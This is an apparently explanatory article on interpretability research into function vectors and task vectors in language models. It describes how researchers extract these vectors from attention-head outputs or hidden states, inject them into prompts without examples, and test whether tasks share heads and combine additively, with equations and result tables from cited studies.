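# Function vectors and task vectors: how language models represent the task a prompt specifies

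## What does it mean for a model to hold a task as a vector?

Function vectors and task vectors are internal states of a language model that encode which task a prompt calls for. Researchers record them while the model processes a few worked examples, then insert them into the model while it processes a different prompt that has no examples. The model often performs the task anyway. Two groups described such vectors independently in 2023, and researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, have regularly worked on them since.

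A language model given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big → " will normally continue with "small", even though the prompt never states the instruction "give the opposite". Only the examples indicate the task. If they had paired adjectives with their comparatives, the answer could have been "bigger", and if they had paired English words with their French translations, it could have been "grand". So by the time the model answers, it must hold the instruction in some form, somewhere in its internal state.

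Performing a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning (ICL). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the example "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn → ", which a model completes with "Yellow". The word "learning" is slightly misleading because ICL doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training fixed. The model must therefore represent the difference between the antonym prompt and the translation prompt in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text.

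It does not follow that any single thing in there deserves the name "the task". The model might compare "big" with each of the earlier words at every step and answer by resemblance, in the manner of a nearest-neighbour method, without ever forming a summary of what the pairs have in common. Hendel and colleagues state the alternative exactly. Write $S$ for the examples, $x$ for the query and $T([S,x])$ for the model's output on both together. The model holds the task as a vector if

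$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S)).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ condenses the examples into one vector without using the query, and $f$ applies that vector to the query without using the examples directly. A transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) doesn't have to split the work this way, because it has access to both $S$ and $x$ at every layer.

### Where in the model a task could sit

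A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model used repeatedly in the early experiments, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 model has 80.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token position the residual stream. No layer replaces it. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. For the last token of the prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write this as

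$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j},$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head.

An MLP works on one token position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier token, takes a weighted mixture of what it reads there, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens a head reads from is separable from what it copies from them. Each head adds its output independently of the others. In the antonym prompt, the model must predict the answer at the final arrow. The information about "hot", "cold", "up" and "down" entered the model at earlier positions, and only attention heads can bring it to that arrow, so Todd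 and colleagues search for the task among the outputs of heads.

The additive design also explains why researchers would try inserting a task by hand. Because layers communicate by adding vectors to a stream, an experimenter can add one too, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution. Adding a vector to the stream, or overwriting a hidden state with it, is called injection. But MLPs and attention patterns are nonlinear, so the effect of adding two task vectors need not be the sum of their separate effects. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model then performs some combination of the two tasks.

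### Reading a state and changing it

If a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states can tell antonym prompts from translation prompts, this observation shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. An intervention tests this by changing the state and checking whether the output changes too. The usual method is activation patching, in which researchers store an activation from a run on one prompt and substitute it for the corresponding activation during a run on another.

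Information that a classifier can find in a model may have little effect on the model's output, as a recent experiment on sentence length suggests. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts asking for, say, a 10-word sentence ending in the word "telescope". They paired prompts that differed only in the required length, copied the residual stream at the token "-word" from the shorter-length prompt into the longer-length one, and measured how strongly the model now predicted the final word at the point where the shorter sentence would end. The swap worked from about layer 4 but had almost no effect after layer 18. They interpret this to mean that attention heads in layer 18 collect the length from that token, and that any trace of it left there has no effect afterwards. According to Elhage and colleagues,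 what a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so a classifier might still find the length at that token long after it had stopped affecting the output.

Todd and colleagues aimed to find "causal features rather than just correlations". In a first trial, they averaged GPT-J's last-token state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 while the model processed a zero-shot prompt, which contains the query but no examples. The model then produced correct opposites 24.3% of the time. That is a low score, but nothing in the prompt suggested opposites. This kind of insertion tests whether the vector is sufficient to make the model perform the task. Testing whether the vector is necessary when the prompt includes examples requires removing something instead.

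### Two objects named "task vector"

The two main terms in the literature, function vector and task vector, come from two extraction methods. To compute a function vector, researchers choose a few attention heads for their causal effect, average each head's output over prompts that demonstrate one task, and sum the averages. A task vector, as Hendel and colleagues use the term, is the whole hidden state in the residual stream at the last token of a few-shot prompt, at one middle layer. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two in the same way.

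Unfortunately "task vector" already had an owner. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced it for a difference of weights. They fine-tune a model on a task, that is, train it further on data for that task, and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

$$\tau = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}.$$

Adding $\lambda\tau$ to a model's weights, with the scale $\lambda$ chosen on held-out data, moves the model toward the task. These weight-space task vectors combine well. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of them from eight image-classification tasks, the resulting models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models, and the best model that combined all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting a vector can also reduce an unwanted behavior. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the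 resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

In a footnote, Hendel and colleagues credit the name to the earlier work, say that the two kinds of vector have a similar motivation, and acknowledge that they "overload the term". Both meanings are still in use, and *The Reference Matters* (2026) defines task vectors as differences between fine-tuned and pretrained parameters, with no mention of activations. From here on, "task vector" means the activation, and "weight-space task vector" means the difference in weights.

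A weight-space vector has one entry for every weight, comes from a separate round of training, and changes the model's computation on every later input. An activation vector has one entry for each dimension of the residual stream (thousands, or tens of thousands in large models), already exists inside the unmodified model, and affects only the run in which someone injects it. The 98.9% result is good evidence that differences of weights add, but not that activations do.

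### The older idea that relations add

The hope that tasks might obey some arithmetic is older than either kind of task vector. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied the word vectors that a small neural language model had learned, and found that pairs of words in the same relation tend to differ by about the same vector. The step from "apples" to "apple" is close to the step from "cars" to "car". To solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" they computed

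$$y = x_{\text{king}} - x_{\text{man}} + x_{\text{woman}}$$

and looked for the word whose vector pointed most nearly in the direction of $y$. It was "queen".

The example became famous, but the average result was more modest. On 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", their best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time. They scored 62.2% on verbs, 29.2% on nouns, and 23.9% on adjectives. The regularity is real, since guessing would have scored a small fraction of a percent.

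The constant offset between the vectors for singular and plural words can be seen as a vector for the task "make this plural". If task vectors can be added, then injecting the sum of the vectors for "give the opposite" and "translate into French" into the prompt "big → " might produce "petit". Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors are not offsets between words, but they ask whether the same arithmetic works for functions.

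### Three claims inside "composable primitive"

So the question for everything that follows is whether a task's identity is a reusable unit that composes with others, or an object specific to each task. A composable primitive would be a unit that many tasks reuse, that stays the same across uses, and that combines with other units by a general rule. This packs together three claims, and different experiments bear on each:

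- Many tasks use the same heads. To test this, measure how much each attention head matters for each task and compare the lists.
- One task gives the same vector in every setting. To test this, extract the antonym vector from prompts with arrows, from prompts in question-and-answer form and from a written instruction, then check how similar the results are and whether each can stand in for the others.
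- Vectors combine by a general rule. To test this, fix the rule beforehand (plain addition, say) and apply it to pairs of tasks that played no part in choosing it. If every pair needs its own coefficients, the rule is not very general.

Even if the same attention heads carry the vectors for different tasks, it doesn't follow that a task produces the same vector from one prompt to the next, or that combining two tasks' vectors produces a vector for a meaningful third task.

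The definition of a function vector makes the slide easier still. For a task $t$ it is

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j},$$

where $A$ is the set of selected heads and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is a head's average output on prompts for $t$. The set $A$ has no $t$ in it. Todd and colleagues choose the heads by their average effect over all tasks and then use the same set for every task. Every function vector of a given model thus comes from the same heads by definition, and everything that distinguishes antonyms from translation lies in what those heads write.

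The other claims could also hold if tasks did not share heads. Each task might use its own heads and still produce the same vector every time, and vectors from different heads can still add, since all heads write into the same residual stream. But the claims are not wholly independent. If antonym prompts in different formats yield different vectors, then "the antonym vector plus the French vector" is undefined until we specify which antonym vector.

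### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Much interpretability research looks for circuits, small sets of components responsible for one behaviour. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes most of this work as ad hoc, tailored to a fixed task and a fixed model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) points out that a circuit for each task leaves researchers no better off than having the full model if the model handles every task differently. But if the model relies mostly on a modest number of general building blocks, explaining a few of them explains many behaviours at once.

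Their own evidence favours building blocks. In GPT-2 Medium they compared two tasks: completing "Robert gave a ring to" with the other name in the story, and naming the colour of one object out of several in a list. Of the 32 most important heads in each circuit, 25 were the same. They then adjusted four middle-layer heads so that the colour circuit worked more like the name circuit, and accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is more persuasive than the overlap alone, because the heads affected later parts of the model as expected from their role in the name task. Still, they compared only one pair of tasks, picked because both seemed to require copying one item from several candidates. Dunefsky and colleagues add evidence from countdown heads. They found three in the sentence-length task, then searched ordinary text and found the same heads active at the ends of quoted tweets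 and in the layout of text tables.

But overlap alone is weak evidence. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models and found that the circuits share most of their parts, whether or not the tasks are related. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did: 0.7 percentage points more with one method of finding circuits, and 5.4 with another. In the model they examined closely, most of the shared parts were MLP blocks, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles.

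A model may not use the same mechanism for every version of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) built 32 variants of four tasks and found that a circuit from one variant often did not explain the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task. The study examined circuits, not vectors, and different circuits might still produce the same vector. Even so, the result makes it unsafe to assume that "the antonym task" refers to one object inside the model.

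A head shared across tasks may also do different jobs in them. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines one head in layer 11 across several tasks. On two rule-following tasks, the head's direct contribution to the answer was negative. Removing it lowered the score of the correct word on antonyms but made little difference on country capitals.

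## How is a function vector extracted and tested?

To build a function vector, Todd and colleagues first choose which attention heads' outputs to sum. All 448 heads in GPT-J produce output at the last token of an antonym prompt, but much of it has nothing to do with opposites. To score each head, they alter the examples in a prompt so that the model can't infer the task from them, restore that head's normal output alone, and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers.

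### Scoring one head at a time

Their prompts use a fixed template, in which "Q:" comes before each input word and "A:" before each output. After ten worked pairs comes the query, followed by an empty "A:", and the model continues from that last colon. For each task $t$ they collect a set $P_t$ of 100 such prompts. They keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, since a model that has misread the task is no use for finding its representation. Then they average each head's output at the last token:

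$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

Because the queries vary from prompt to prompt, the query-specific part of a head's output should mostly cancel out in the average. The average keeps the part common to all the antonym prompts, including anything the head would output after a colon regardless of the task.

The spoiled prompts have the same form, but their outputs are shuffled, so "hot" might be paired with "down" and "up" with "small". The examples no longer show how inputs relate to outputs, but they still show the template and what kind of word the answers are, which is enough for a decent guess on some tasks. Across six tasks, GPT-J answers 39.1% of queries correctly after shuffled examples, compared with 5.5% after no examples.

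Now take a scrambled prompt $\tilde p$ whose correct answer is $y$. Run the model on it, overwrite one head's output with its stored average, and leave the other heads alone. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the change in the probability that the model gives to $y$:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y].$$

Averaging this over a task's scrambled prompts gives the head's effect on that task, $E_t$. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of these effects over all the tasks. With $n$ tasks,

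$$\mathrm{AIE} = \frac{E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_n}{n}.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two tasks with two scrambled prompts each, and we restore one head. On the antonym prompts, the probability of the right answer rises from 0.20 to 0.26 on the first and from 0.30 to 0.32 on the second. The effects are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. On the translation prompts, it rises from 0.05 to 0.09 on the first and stays at 0.10 on the second, so the effects are 0.04 and 0, which average 0.02. The head's AIE is $(0.04+0.02)/2 = 0.03$.

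In GPT-J, the calculation covers 18 tasks with 25 scrambled prompts each, or about 200,000 runs of the model, each with one head restored. The largest AIE of any head is about 0.053, which means that restoring that head makes the right answer about five percentage points more likely on average. The maximum is about 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, which has 5,120 heads. No single head comes close to restoring the task, and most have no measurable effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) plots the distribution of AIE scores and finds a peak at zero with a long tail to the right.

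Because the formula averages over tasks, it favours heads that help on many of them. A head that raised the right answer's probability by 0.5 on one task and did nothing on the 17 others would score only 0.028, about half the score of GPT-J's top head. It is therefore unsurprising that the top-scoring heads matter for many tasks, but Todd and colleagues also break down GPT-J's scores by task and find that the same heads stand out fairly consistently.

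The ranking also gives a negative score to any head that suppresses the right answer, however strongly that head responds to the task, so a function vector in the original sense leaves such heads out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* keeps them because it screens heads partly by the absolute size of their direct contribution to the answer.

### From scores to a vector

The function vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' averages. For example, in a model with a two-dimensional residual stream, if only two heads were selected and their averages were $(2,3)$ and $(-1,1)$, the function vector would be $(1,4)$.

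Todd and colleagues use 10 heads in GPT-J, 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), and 100 in Llama 2 70B. That is about 2% of the heads in most of these models and 3% in Llama 2 13B. They chose 10 for GPT-J because accuracy on most tasks stopped improving much beyond that, though on some tasks it kept rising. For the larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the total number of heads. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) also sets the number of heads empirically and uses more in larger models. The evidence that a few heads carry the task is therefore that accuracy levels off as more are added, and there is no sharp boundary between heads that carry the task and heads that don't.

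Nine of the ten GPT-J heads are in layers 8 to 15, and the tenth is in layer 24. On few-shot prompts, they attend mainly to the example outputs, such as "cold" and "down". Three of them are also induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

The ranking of heads seems fairly robust to changes in the procedure. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* drops the scrambled examples and measures how much each head's average output helps on a zero-shot prompt. In GPT-J and the newer Qwen3-4B, the high-scoring heads again start in the middle layers, though they extend into the late ones. The number of examples doesn't matter much either. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats the extraction in Llama 2 7B with 4 to 10 examples per prompt and finds consistent heads for each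 task. As the number of examples increases, vectors from neighbouring example counts come to point in almost exactly the same direction.

To test the vector, Todd and colleagues add it at the last token of a new prompt, normally at a single layer about a third of the way up (layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in Llama 2 70B). Six of the ten GPT-J heads lie above layer 9, so the injection adds their outputs earlier than the model normally would. The justification is that nearby layers read from and write to roughly the same vector space. As a check, they also tried adding each head's average output at that head's own layer instead. This worked about equally well on most of the six tasks tested, but worse on French translation and better on past tenses.

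### Accuracy without examples

The main tests use six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalizing a word, naming a country's capital, translating English words into French, putting verbs into the past tense, and making nouns plural. The table gives average accuracy over the six. A response counts as correct if the model's top prediction is the right word, or the word's first token if it has several.

| Model and intervention | Scrambled examples | No examples |
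|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J + average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J + function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, nothing added | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX + function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B + function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The average hidden state, the cruder vector from the first trial, helps nearly as much as the function vector when scrambled examples supply the format, but it barely helps on a query with no examples. This is good evidence that choosing heads makes a difference, since the hidden state already includes the outputs of the chosen heads, at least those from lower layers, along with everything else. Some of the gap may come from the choice of layer, since the average hidden state scored higher in the first trial, which covered only antonyms and used layer 12 instead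 of layer 9.

These percentages count only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten examples. If GPT-J got 80 of 100 queries right with examples, and the function vector led it to answer 46 of those 80 correctly, the score would be 57.5%. The score is best read as the share of the model's few-shot ability that the vector recovers. Todd and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the unfiltered queries and found very similar results, with slight drops on a few tasks, so the filter doesn't inflate the scores much.

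On 34 further tasks, the function vectors reach 46.1% accuracy without examples in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Many of these tasks are extractive, meaning that the answer appears in the query, as in "choose the last item of the list" or "find the person's name in this sentence". The AIE ranking used only abstractive tasks, where the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. The heads chosen on abstractive tasks also yield working vectors for extractive ones, which is stronger evidence that tasks share heads than the definition alone provides.

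However, the averages include some failures. In GPT-J, the vectors have little effect for synonyms, sentiment, the sport an athlete plays, and putting a first letter in lower case. There is also no evidence about tasks that the model can't learn from examples, because the method needs correct runs to average.

### Other templates and ordinary sentences

If a function vector represents only the task, it should work regardless of the prompt's format. Todd and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts that used a "Q:" and "A:" template, then injected them into GPT-J on prompts that used 20 other templates, including "input: … output: …", "x: … f(x): …" and a plain arrow. Averaged over the six tasks, the vectors raised accuracy from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with scrambled examples and from 6.2% to 40.0% on prompts with no examples.

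They describe this as similar to performance with the original template, which seems generous. Most of the effect survives the change of format, but 40.0% is well below 57.5%, and results varied a lot (the standard deviation was 16.7 points). They also test one vector in many templates, but never extract new vectors from those templates to see whether they match the original.

The results on ordinary sentences are more striking. GPT-J generated five more tokens after a sentence such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a word in place of x. The word's antonym appeared 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. For "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the vector raised the rate from 2.4% to 52.7%, even though the correct completion is a synonym. For example, GPT-J with the vector gives "heal" as a synonym for "injure".

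How well this works depends on the sentence and the task. In "When I think of x, I usually", the antonym appears 61.1% of the time, but the French translation only 19.0% and the past tense only 16.1%. This test is also more lenient than the zero-shot test, because the right word can appear anywhere in the five generated tokens and the experimenters add the vector again at each one. But without the vector, the model almost never gives these answers, so leniency can't explain much of the result.

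In some cases the vector did more than the examples demonstrated. The French vector came from prompts that translate single words, yet GPT-J sometimes translated "link" as "lien" and then continued in French. One possible interpretation is that the vector encodes something like "switch to French", which would produce a one-word translation in a word list. The label "English-to-French translation" comes from the prompts, and their examples may not be enough to determine which of several related tasks the model represents.

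The experiment shows that later layers can respond to the vector in an ordinary sentence. Todd and colleagues suggest that the model uses a similar representation when it continues natural text, but the experiment does not show that earlier layers would produce the same vector there.

### Another way to choose the heads

All of these tests take the AIE heads as given. If those are the only heads that carry the task, another sensible method should find either roughly the same heads or worse ones. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) provides such a method, and neither prediction holds in general.

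They start from what a head does in ordinary text. By averaging how much attention it pays from one type of token to another over a large corpus, they predict what the head would normally write at a given token, such as the final colon of a prompt. They call this the head's mean field. Then they subtract the prediction from what the head writes on average at the colon of few-shot prompts for a task. In the notation used so far,

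$$r^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}(\text{colon}),$$

where $\hat a_{\ell j}(\text{colon})$ is the mean-field prediction. They rank heads by the length of $r$, so a head scores highly if the task's examples make it write something unusual. The ranking needs no scrambled prompts, and one run per prompt covers all the heads at once. The AIE takes a separate run per head for every scrambled prompt.

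The difference $r$ can also replace the plain average when building the vector, which gives two choices of heads and two choices of what to add up. Adler and colleagues tried all four combinations in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 208 heads, using the top ten heads in each case. They computed a separate AIE ranking for each task, which the original method does not do. The scores below are the share of 120 held-out queries that the model answered correctly with the vector and no examples.

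| Task | Heads shared | AIE heads, plain average | AIE heads, difference | Mean-field heads, plain average | Mean-field heads, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 of 10 | 57% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| Country to capital | 2–3 of 10 | 91% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| Past tense | 3 of 10 | 47% | 87% | 96% | 93% |
| Country to language | 2 of 10 | 27% | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Country to currency | 2–3 of 10 | 7% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
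| English to French | 2 of 10 | 0% | 10% | 38% | 26% |

The two rankings share only two or three heads in ten for every task, and which set works better depends on the task. The mean-field heads are useless for capitals and currencies. The AIE heads do poorly on French translation, and their plain average scores far lower on past tenses. Adler and colleagues conclude that neither selection wins overall. But using the AIE heads with the difference vector, which subtracts what the heads would have written anyway, averages 58% over the six tasks. No other combination averages above 43%, so it seems the best single choice for all six.

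They repeated the comparison while adding each head's vector at its own layer, which raised accuracy overall. AIE heads still did better on capitals and currencies, mean-field heads still did better on past tenses, languages and translation, and the two did equally well on antonyms. They also tried ranking heads by the size of their average output on task prompts, without subtracting anything, and accuracy on capitals fell to zero. Apparently some heads write large vectors whatever the task, and including those heads doesn't help.

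In GPT-J, the results are much more favorable to the original claim. Adler and colleagues compared the ten published heads with the top ten by mean-field difference on three tasks. The two sets shared seven heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses, and their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable on all three, at about 85%, 76%, and 97 to 100%. Random sets of ten heads scored 0 to 1%, so the choice of heads matters. Perhaps the four to seven shared heads produce most of the effect in both sums. A vector built only from the heads that the two lists don't share would test this well.

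The Gemma result is harder to explain away, because the two sets of heads barely overlap, yet both give high accuracy on antonyms and past tenses. The AIE heads cluster in layers 12 to 15, with the same head ranked first on all six tasks, while the mean-field heads are mostly in layers 6 to 9 and vary more from task to task. The earlier heads may gather information about the task that the later ones read and pass on, so that an experimenter can intercept it at either stage. These accuracy scores can't confirm that they do, but if they do, more than one set of heads can carry the same task in the same model.

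How much tasks share heads therefore also depends on the method used to find them. The sharing is extensive in both models when heads are selected by AIE, but weaker in Gemma when they are selected by mean-field difference. *Causality ≠ Invariance* reports a starker disagreement, with almost no overlap between the top 20 heads by AIE and the top 20 by how consistently they represent a concept across prompt formats. The consistent heads had little causal effect in its patching tests, however, so unlike the mean-field heads, they aren't an alternative set of heads that carry the task.

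A vector can also carry information about the task even when its accuracy score is low. When Adler and colleagues injected their difference vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, the model named a capital city for all 120 queries, but almost never the right one. The vector conveyed what kind of answer to give, but the model failed to connect that with the country in the query.

### Training the vector directly

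One can also ask whether there is anything special about the *average*. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, start from an ordinary function vector and improve it by gradient descent, the method that trains the networks themselves. They add the vector at layer 12, give the model a query without examples, and measure how badly it predicts the right answer. Then they adjust the vector to reduce that error, plus a penalty that keeps the vector from growing too long:

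$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y_{\text{predicted}}, y_{\text{true}}) + \lambda\lVert v\rVert.$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of error for a predicted probability distribution. The model's weights never change. The paper describes the training set as about 20 word pairs, but this is closer to a minimum for some datasets. It uses 18 to 987 pairs for tasks from the original function-vector work, and ten pairs for each of 79 more abstract relations such as "cause and effect".

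On the simpler word-pair tasks, GPT-J's accuracy without examples was 5.1% with no vector, 54.1% with the original function vector and 87.2% with the fine-tuned one. The corresponding figures were 2.8%, 65.9% and 90.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.4%, 16.7% and 61.8% for the much smaller GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-J, the fine-tuned vectors roughly match the accuracy of ten examples in the prompt.

The gap was widest on three harder tasks: sorting news stories by topic, answering multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment. In Llama 3.1 8B, the original function vectors lowered accuracy on these tasks from 23.7% to 9.8%, while the fine-tuned vectors raised it to 79.8%. One vector at one layer is evidently enough to get the model to do these tasks, so the original vectors must have failed because the averaging or the choice of heads lost something.

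Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a vector trained to produce right answers will, unsurprisingly, produce more of them. Their control, which starts training from random numbers instead of a function vector, is harder to reconcile with the idea of a special vector. The trained result is usually weaker, and larger models need more training to catch up, but it still works. So a vector can make the model perform a task without having come from the model's own few-shot computation.

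If many different vectors pass the zero-shot test, including some produced by optimization, passing it can't show that a vector is *the* model's representation of the task. There is a better case for the original function vector than for a trained one, because it is built entirely from what the model's own heads output while doing the task, and only the choice of heads was fitted to the answers. That may also be why it is less accurate. Still, it is probably just one usable estimate of the task representation, with noise from the averaging and some parts missing. The same goes for the list of heads used to build it.

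Fine-tuning the vectors may also bring the model's representations of relations closer to human judgments, rather than only helping it produce the right word. Kang and colleagues compared how similar the model's activations were for different word pairs with how similar people judged the relations between those pairs to be. In one of two sets of human judgments, the correlation rose from 0.67 with the original vectors to 0.83 with the fine-tuned ones. In the other, it rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.

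## How do the examples in a prompt build the vector?

Todd and colleagues average each head's output over 100 prompts, but a model must build its representation of the task from the few examples in one prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang, Bakalova and Hahn decompose the function vector of a single prompt and find that it is close to a weighted sum of vectors contributed by each example, with more weight on examples that make the task clear.

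### Taking one prompt's vector apart

Wang and colleagues choose heads by their AIE, as before, but they sum the heads' outputs on a single prompt $p$, without averaging over prompts. This gives a vector $v(p)$ for that prompt.

To isolate example $i$, they block the final token's attention to everything except that example and the query, run the model again, and sum the outputs of the same heads. Call the result $v_i(p)$. For prompts with $n$ examples, they then look for weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ such that

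$$v(p) \approx w_1v_1(p) + w_2v_2(p) + \dots + w_nv_n(p).$$

Some of this additivity follows from how attention works. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of what it reads, so if its attention weights were fixed, its output would split exactly into one part per example. But the weights depend on the whole prompt, because each head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens, so removing four examples can change the weight on the fifth. The fit also has few free parameters. The same $n$ weights have to work for a whole batch of prompts, and each vector in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries.

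The experiments cover three Gemma 2 models and three Llama 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion weights. They use five ordinary tasks (capitals, athletes' sports, the countries of national parks, past tenses and French translation) and five that deliberately include ambiguous examples. In Gemma-2-2B, with three or five examples per prompt, the weighted sum has an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means the same direction. It explains at least 87.5% of the variance on average.

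As a baseline for these figures, Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct each prompt's vector from the examples of *other* prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and the explained variance 70 to 80%. So a large part of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common, and a smaller part from the particular examples. The common part may include some effects of the prompt format as well as the task. When they shuffled the vectors' dimensions and flipped signs at random, the fit fell to about zero, so the fit isn't just a general property of such vectors.

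They also tested whether the weighted sum works as a function vector by injecting it into zero-shot prompts and comparing its accuracy with the real vector's. For each vector, they took the best result over a range of layers and injection strengths. According to their conference slides, the weighted sum recovers at least 97% of the real vector's accuracy.

The approximation seems to get rougher in longer prompts. In a small check with 20 examples per prompt, the weighted sum for capitals explained only 69% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, yet its accuracy was 12% higher than the real vector's. For the past-tense task with ambiguous examples, the sum explained 81% of the variance but recovered only 82% of the accuracy. The unexplained part evidently matters for some tasks and not others, so explained variance doesn't reliably indicate how much of the task the sum loses.

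Computing one vector per example is not new. *Implicit In-context Learning* (2024) also does this, then merges the vectors with a plain average. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector acts as a single example distilled from the original ones. Wang and colleagues' contribution is mostly about how the vectors are weighted.

### Two ambiguous examples and a clear one

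In the prompt "let → let, put → put, buy → bought, make → ", the first two pairs could be examples of either forming the past tense or copying the word. Only "buy → bought" rules out copying.

To see why weights help, imagine a two-dimensional vector whose first entry pushes the model toward the past tense and whose second pushes it toward copying. Suppose that "let" and "put" each contribute $(1,1)$, since they fit both tasks equally well, and that "buy" contributes $(2,0)$. With equal weights, the sum is

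$$\tfrac13(1,1)+\tfrac13(1,1)+\tfrac13(2,0) \approx (1.33,\;0.67),$$

which favours the past tense by two to one. If the clear example gets a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the sum is

$$0.2(1,1)+0.2(1,1)+0.6(2,0) = (1.6,\;0.4),$$

which favours it by four to one. The contributions are the same in both sums. Only the weights have changed.

These numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues measured the real weights on similar prompts. In their French set, "menu → menu" is ambiguous and "soldier → soldat" is clear. In their Japanese set, the ambiguous examples are translations that are also correct in Chinese. They ran each prompt through the normal model and through a modified one in which the examples can't attend to each other. The table gives the fitted weights for past tenses in Gemma-2-2B.

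| Past-tense prompts | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, examples isolated | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary, normal model | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Only 2 and 4 clear, examples isolated | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Only 2 and 4 clear, normal model | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

On ordinary prompts with isolated examples, later examples contribute more. In the normal model, this bias mostly disappears, and on the ambiguous prompts the two clear examples contribute the most while the last one's contribution drops to about zero.

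The weight on example 2 is weaker evidence than the weight on example 4, because example 2 also gets the largest weight on four of the five ordinary tasks, where only its position sets it apart. In the normal model, example 4's weight is between 0.15 and 0.28 on the five ordinary tasks, and between 0.37 and 0.50 on the five ambiguous ones.

### Where the extra weight comes from

An attention head compares a *query vector* at the current token with a *key vector* at each earlier token, attends most where the two match, and copies a *value vector* from there. (The query vector is not the same as the query word in the prompt.) So when examples can attend to each other, the function vector could improve because the heads attend to better examples or because they copy better information from the same ones.

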